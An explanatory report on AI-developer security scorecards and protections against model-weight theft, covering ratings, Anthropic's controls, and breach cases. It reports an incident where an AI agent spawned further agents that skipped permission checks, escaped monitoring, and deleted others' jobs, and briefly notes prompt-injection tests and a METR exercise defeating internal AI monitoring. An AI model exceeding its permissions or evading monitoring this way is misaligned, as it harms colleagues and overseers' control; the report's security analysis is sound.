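An older project, AI Lab Watch, scored developers on their efforts to avoid catastrophic risks. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, gave security its own category, so readers could see a poor security score without breaking down the total. Stein-Perlman also had to rely largely on public information. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site's last update was on 15 September 2025, so it is more useful as an example of how to lay out a scorecard than as a guide to companies' security in late 2026.

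### Cloudflare's automated scores

Expert reviewers can cover only a few companies, but office workers may use hundreds of AI tools. In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced automated scores to help its customers decide which tools to allow. Its software collects information from trust pages, privacy policies and other public documents, then scores each tool against fixed criteria.

Each tool gets two scores out of five. One covers the company's general security, including data retention, login protections, past incidents, financial stability and certificates such as SOC 2. The other covers matters specific to AI, such as ISO 42001 certification and whether the company trains its models on customers' data.

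Fixed criteria should give two companies the same score if they publish the same facts, whereas a panel of reviewers cannot guarantee this. Software can also check published documents for changes far more often than a panel that meets twice a year. A customer can use the results to reject a tool that keeps data indefinitely or trains on everything its users type.

The scores depend heavily on the documents being true. Software that searches a trust page for "SOC 2" would have counted the report LiteLLM obtained through Delve, while a person who read the full report might have become suspicious. Cloudflare also sells services to some AI companies, including OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in keeping good relations with companies it may rate. Publishing the criteria helps because customers can check a surprising score against the documents.

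### Tests of models under the name of security

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, publishes an AI Security Leaderboard, which mainly compares how well models and their safeguards resist attempts to get harmful answers from them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, launched RiskRubric with several companies in 2025. RiskRubric gives models letter grades in six areas, including security and privacy. The security tests include jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

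These tests help anyone building a product with a model, because a customer-service bot that follows instructions hidden in an email could send private records to a stranger. But if two inference providers offer the same free model with the same settings, it will resist jailbreaks equally well at both, even if one provider deletes prompts immediately and the other keeps them in a public storage bucket.

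The word "security" is ambiguous in much of the field. The contents list of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a "Security and Safety" section that covers government safety institutes and model benchmarks, including one for jailbreaks. The AI Safety Index uses "privacy" in a similarly ambiguous way. One of its model tests gives OpenAI's model a "privacy" score of 0.64 and Mistral's a score of 0.42, but these scores describe only how the models behave.

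A customer can avoid the confusion by asking what would raise the score. A scorecard is about the model if better training would raise the score, and at least partly about the company's systems if cancelling old passwords would.

### Disclosure and protection

Scorecards based on documents reward companies for publishing. Suppose one developer has 20 good security measures and describes 8 of them, while another has 12 and describes them all. A grader who counts published measures will rank the second developer higher.

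Some secrecy is legitimate. A developer that published the location of every copy of its weights, or the rules its monitoring system uses to detect thieves, would help attackers. California's SB 53 allows companies to remove such details from their published plans for this reason. A grader who gives an F for every missing detail would encourage companies to take unnecessary risks.

But companies can disclose a lot without helping a thief. They can say what class of attacker they aim to stop, whether they have reached that goal, who checked, when, and which systems the check didn't cover. Google DeepMind already publishes its recommended levels. A criminal group learns very little about how to get in from knowing that a company aims for SL3. If a company refuses to name any goal and doesn't explain why, customers can't tell whether it is well guarded or careless.

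The Index's results are not enough to show whether companies with high grades are well protected. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have all had security failures. But reviewers saw the incidents at DeepSeek and Mistral before grading them, so those two cases cannot be used to test whether the grades predict security failures. OpenAI, which came second, also lost customers' details. Nine companies are too few for a reliable test, as were the ten that Cybernews graded.

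The institute accepts much of this criticism. It acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot verify their claims, and that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It responds by choosing indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences, and by letting companies fill gaps through the survey. It also argues that visible grades create "reputational pressure" to improve. This is plausible for problems a company can fix by publishing a document, such as a missing whistleblower policy, but grades are much less likely to make a company improve protections that the Index cannot measure.

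Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a different objection from Mistral, that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts. The objection is reasonable for the protection of weights, because nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. The EU's Code of Practice makes an exemption on similar grounds. But Mistral also holds source code, training data and customers' prompts that it does not release, and the theft of its repositories shows that it needs to protect them.

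Graders could show the missing evidence more clearly by giving infrastructure security its own column and writing "unknown" where they have none. An F would then mean that they had found a serious weakness. Most entries would be "unknown" at first, but an online shop would no longer mistake a C+ for an assessment of how safely Anthropic stores its customers' messages.

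## Protection against model theft: security reviews and the companies' own reports

Scorecards contain little information about how well AI companies guard their model weights, but on 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that had rated this. The reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. A company at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal groups, but not skilled hackers working for a government such as China's.

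### The ratings

The *Financial Times* relied on two unnamed people who knew the results. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Articles in many outlets, including ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) and Georgakopoulos's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), repeated the ratings from the *Financial Times* without confirming them independently.

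Two former US officials commented by name. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security. Neuberger and Jason Clinton, who was Anthropic's head of security at the time, had both contributed to the earlier RAND study that proposed the security levels.

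Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This objection is also the main public evidence that RAND did the rating, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards.

The objection casts more doubt on the exact placing around SL3 than on the finding that neither company has reached SL4. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a reviewer who learns of one missing measure can rule out that level and those above it. To confirm a level, the reviewer has to check every required measure, which is hardly possible from outside.

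In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI gave a similar warning. It met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, and concluded that some of these companies had very weak protection against spies, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Insiders have access that outside reviewers lack, but those who agree to talk may be the most worried.

### Anthropic's account of its own security

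An appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the security of the company's model weights. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It says they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Such a state might use one flaw to take over an employee's laptop and another to get from there to a server. Installing every available update would not help, because no update exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

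Anthropic therefore disputes the ratings but accepts their main point, that it could not reliably stop a capable state from stealing its models. This admission is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. Anthropic also said that no other frontier developer meets this standard, but it is much less able to judge other companies' security than its own, and the comparison makes its own weakness look more acceptable.

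The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may also explain why a reviewer would put Anthropic slightly below SL3. RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop disgruntled employees, some of whom will be very skilled.

Anthropic names ten controls in the appendix:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows down anyone copying large files out |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second person's consent before anyone can access the weights |
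| Binary allowlisting | Blocks every program that is not on an approved list |
| Hardware security keys | Requires a physical device to log in, so a stolen password is not enough |
| Device authorisation | Accepts only computers that the company has approved |
| Storage location restrictions | Limits where in the cloud staff can put data |
| Hourly re-authentication | Makes powerful cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour |
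| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in one part of the network from reaching the rest |
| Central monitoring | Collects activity records and searches them for unusual behaviour |
| Network source policies | Rejects powerful commands from unapproved locations |

The list is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, then removed the caveats from the public version without identifying which six. The secrecy is understandable, but an independent reviewer could have read the full version and published an opinion on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request such a review but had not, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

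Anthropic's descriptions of its own failures are more informative. In April 2026 it learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flaw had given access to models for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip and said that nobody had taken weights or customer data. The quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic's own monitoring had not alerted it to the problem.

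In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. Staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. If it had copied files instead, they might not have noticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but it still doesn't monitor some employees' use of AI on sensitive clusters.

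A METR employee with inside access spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This outside test did not cover the ten controls on weights, but it is better evidence than a list of measures because someone tried to get past the monitoring.

### Two-party approval and limits on outgoing data

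In an early post on protecting frontier models, Anthropic explained how two-party approval works. Nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An engineer who needs to work on one asks a colleague for approval, gives a business reason, and receives access for a limited time. A thief who steals one employee's login still needs to persuade or deceive somebody else.

Engineers may approve requests out of habit, particularly if they receive dozens a day. The rule also fails if an attacker controls two suitable accounts. Harjas's *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how they used Anthropic's Claude to do it. Tom's Hardware reported that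 they reached OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change to prove they had access.

Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, points out that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. It therefore shows that OpenAI invites people to look for flaws, as well as that a flaw existed. The two accounts may have had no control over model weights, but if a small firm can hijack them, a state probably can too.

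Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" when it introduced ASL-3 in 2025, as part of a set of more than 100 controls. To be sure of catching a thief in time, a company has to keep the rate below:

Highest safe rate = size of the weights ÷ time to detect the thief

For one terabyte of weights and a detection time of 30 days, the limit is about 0.39 megabytes a second. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can halve the size of the weights by storing each number less precisely, so the limit should be about half as high.

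Such a low limit is practical for a research cluster but not for everything a company sends to its customers. A provider that writes a billion answers a day, at four kilobytes each, sends out four terabytes daily, or four times the size of the weights. The provider can instead limit each group of servers separately. With 1,000 groups, each would send an average of about 46 kilobytes a second. If every group were capped at 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who controlled one group would need almost four months to copy the weights, and a thief who controlled ten would need less than 12 days.

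### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described similar measures in a 2024 post about its research systems. Several people had to approve access to stored weights, and its research machines could connect only to a fixed list of internet addresses. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had added fingerprint checks, moved some of its technology to isolated machines, and begun telling employees only about the projects they worked on.

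These accounts describe what OpenAI has put in place, but not which attackers it believes it can stop. Anthropic's admission is more useful to an outsider. More recently, OpenAI published a five-part cybersecurity action plan. The first part, on "democratizing" cyber defence, concerns other organisations' security more than OpenAI's own.

Google DeepMind publishes the security levels it recommends but not the level it has reached, and the *Financial Times* story did not include a rating for it. Google may be better protected than OpenAI and Anthropic because it owns many of its data centres and has defended itself against state hackers for years. The missing rating is not evidence that it is better protected.

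### What thieves have taken

The International AI Safety Report, by a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. That finding holds better for the leading developers than for smaller companies. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which offers writing and image tools, and its image models soon circulated online. Weights have also leaked through people who had permission to use them. Somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.

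The 2026 incident that came closest to model theft was at Fireworks AI, where an intruder accessed incomplete model weights in some customers' accounts. The weights were probably from customers' own versions of existing models.

The lack of a confirmed model theft at a leading developer is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a theft can go unnoticed and a company that notices one may keep quiet. OpenAI kept quiet after a hacker got into its internal messaging system in early 2023, an incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists among the notable failures at frontier companies.

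The hacker took details from a forum where OpenAI employees discussed new technology, but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024.

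An insider carried out the best-documented theft from a leading AI company. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022. Prosecutors said that Ding pasted their contents into a notes program on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. Ding had meanwhile taken a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another.

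Google discovered the full extent of the copying in late December 2023, about 19 months after it began. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Because the evidence persuaded a jury, the case supports firmer conclusions than a press report from unnamed sources.

Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them, but no model weights. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped, because at three kilobytes a page the text would fill about six megabytes, which takes about six seconds to send even at one megabyte a second.

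Other research secrets are just as easy to carry. According to ynet, the US National Security Agency warned two days before the *Financial Times* story that AI companies had made unpublished discoveries that threaten some encryption, although officials saw no immediate or widespread danger. A spy might need only a few pages to reproduce such a discovery.

### Whether stronger security is worth the delay

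Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that these measures could slow the development of new models. OpenAI has had some trouble with limiting access. After it restricted information in 2025, one person told the *Financial Times* that employees at first had access to either everything or nothing.

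A simple example shows why people disagree about the trade-off between security and research speed. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and stricter security would slow its research by 20% for a year. It would lose 2.4 months of progress, while a theft would eliminate its six-month lead. If the lead were all that mattered, the measures would be worthwhile only if they cut the chance of a theft that year by more than 40 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 6). If they slowed research by only 5%, the cut would have to exceed 10 points.

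The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do by using the model for cyberattacks or weapons research. Including it justifies strict security even if that causes a longer delay. Harjas argues that American developers should not advance their models until they can keep out state hackers. In Harjas's view, a lead over China is useful mainly because it gives developers time to make their models safe, and a theft would end the lead just when they needed that time.

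Guarding the weights more strictly gains less time if rivals can already get most of what they want more easily through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of another company's model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this with American models. But Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as developers make distillation harder and check their customers more carefully.

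A developer can reduce the delay by applying the strictest rules only to its most capable models. Anthropic uses one such model, which it calls Model 2, only internally, so isolating the weights would not cut off any customers. Its researchers would still work more slowly, and a company that relies on such a model to speed up its research may want to avoid that slowdown most of all.

Competition gives each company a reason to wait for others to improve their security first. A developer that accepts a 20% slowdown may lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer to be safer. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require companies to do more. Rosen also wants the government to help companies by sharing classified information about threats and lending them security specialists. Officials know which methods foreign spies are using, so they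 could help a company choose the measures that stop the most likely thefts with the least delay.
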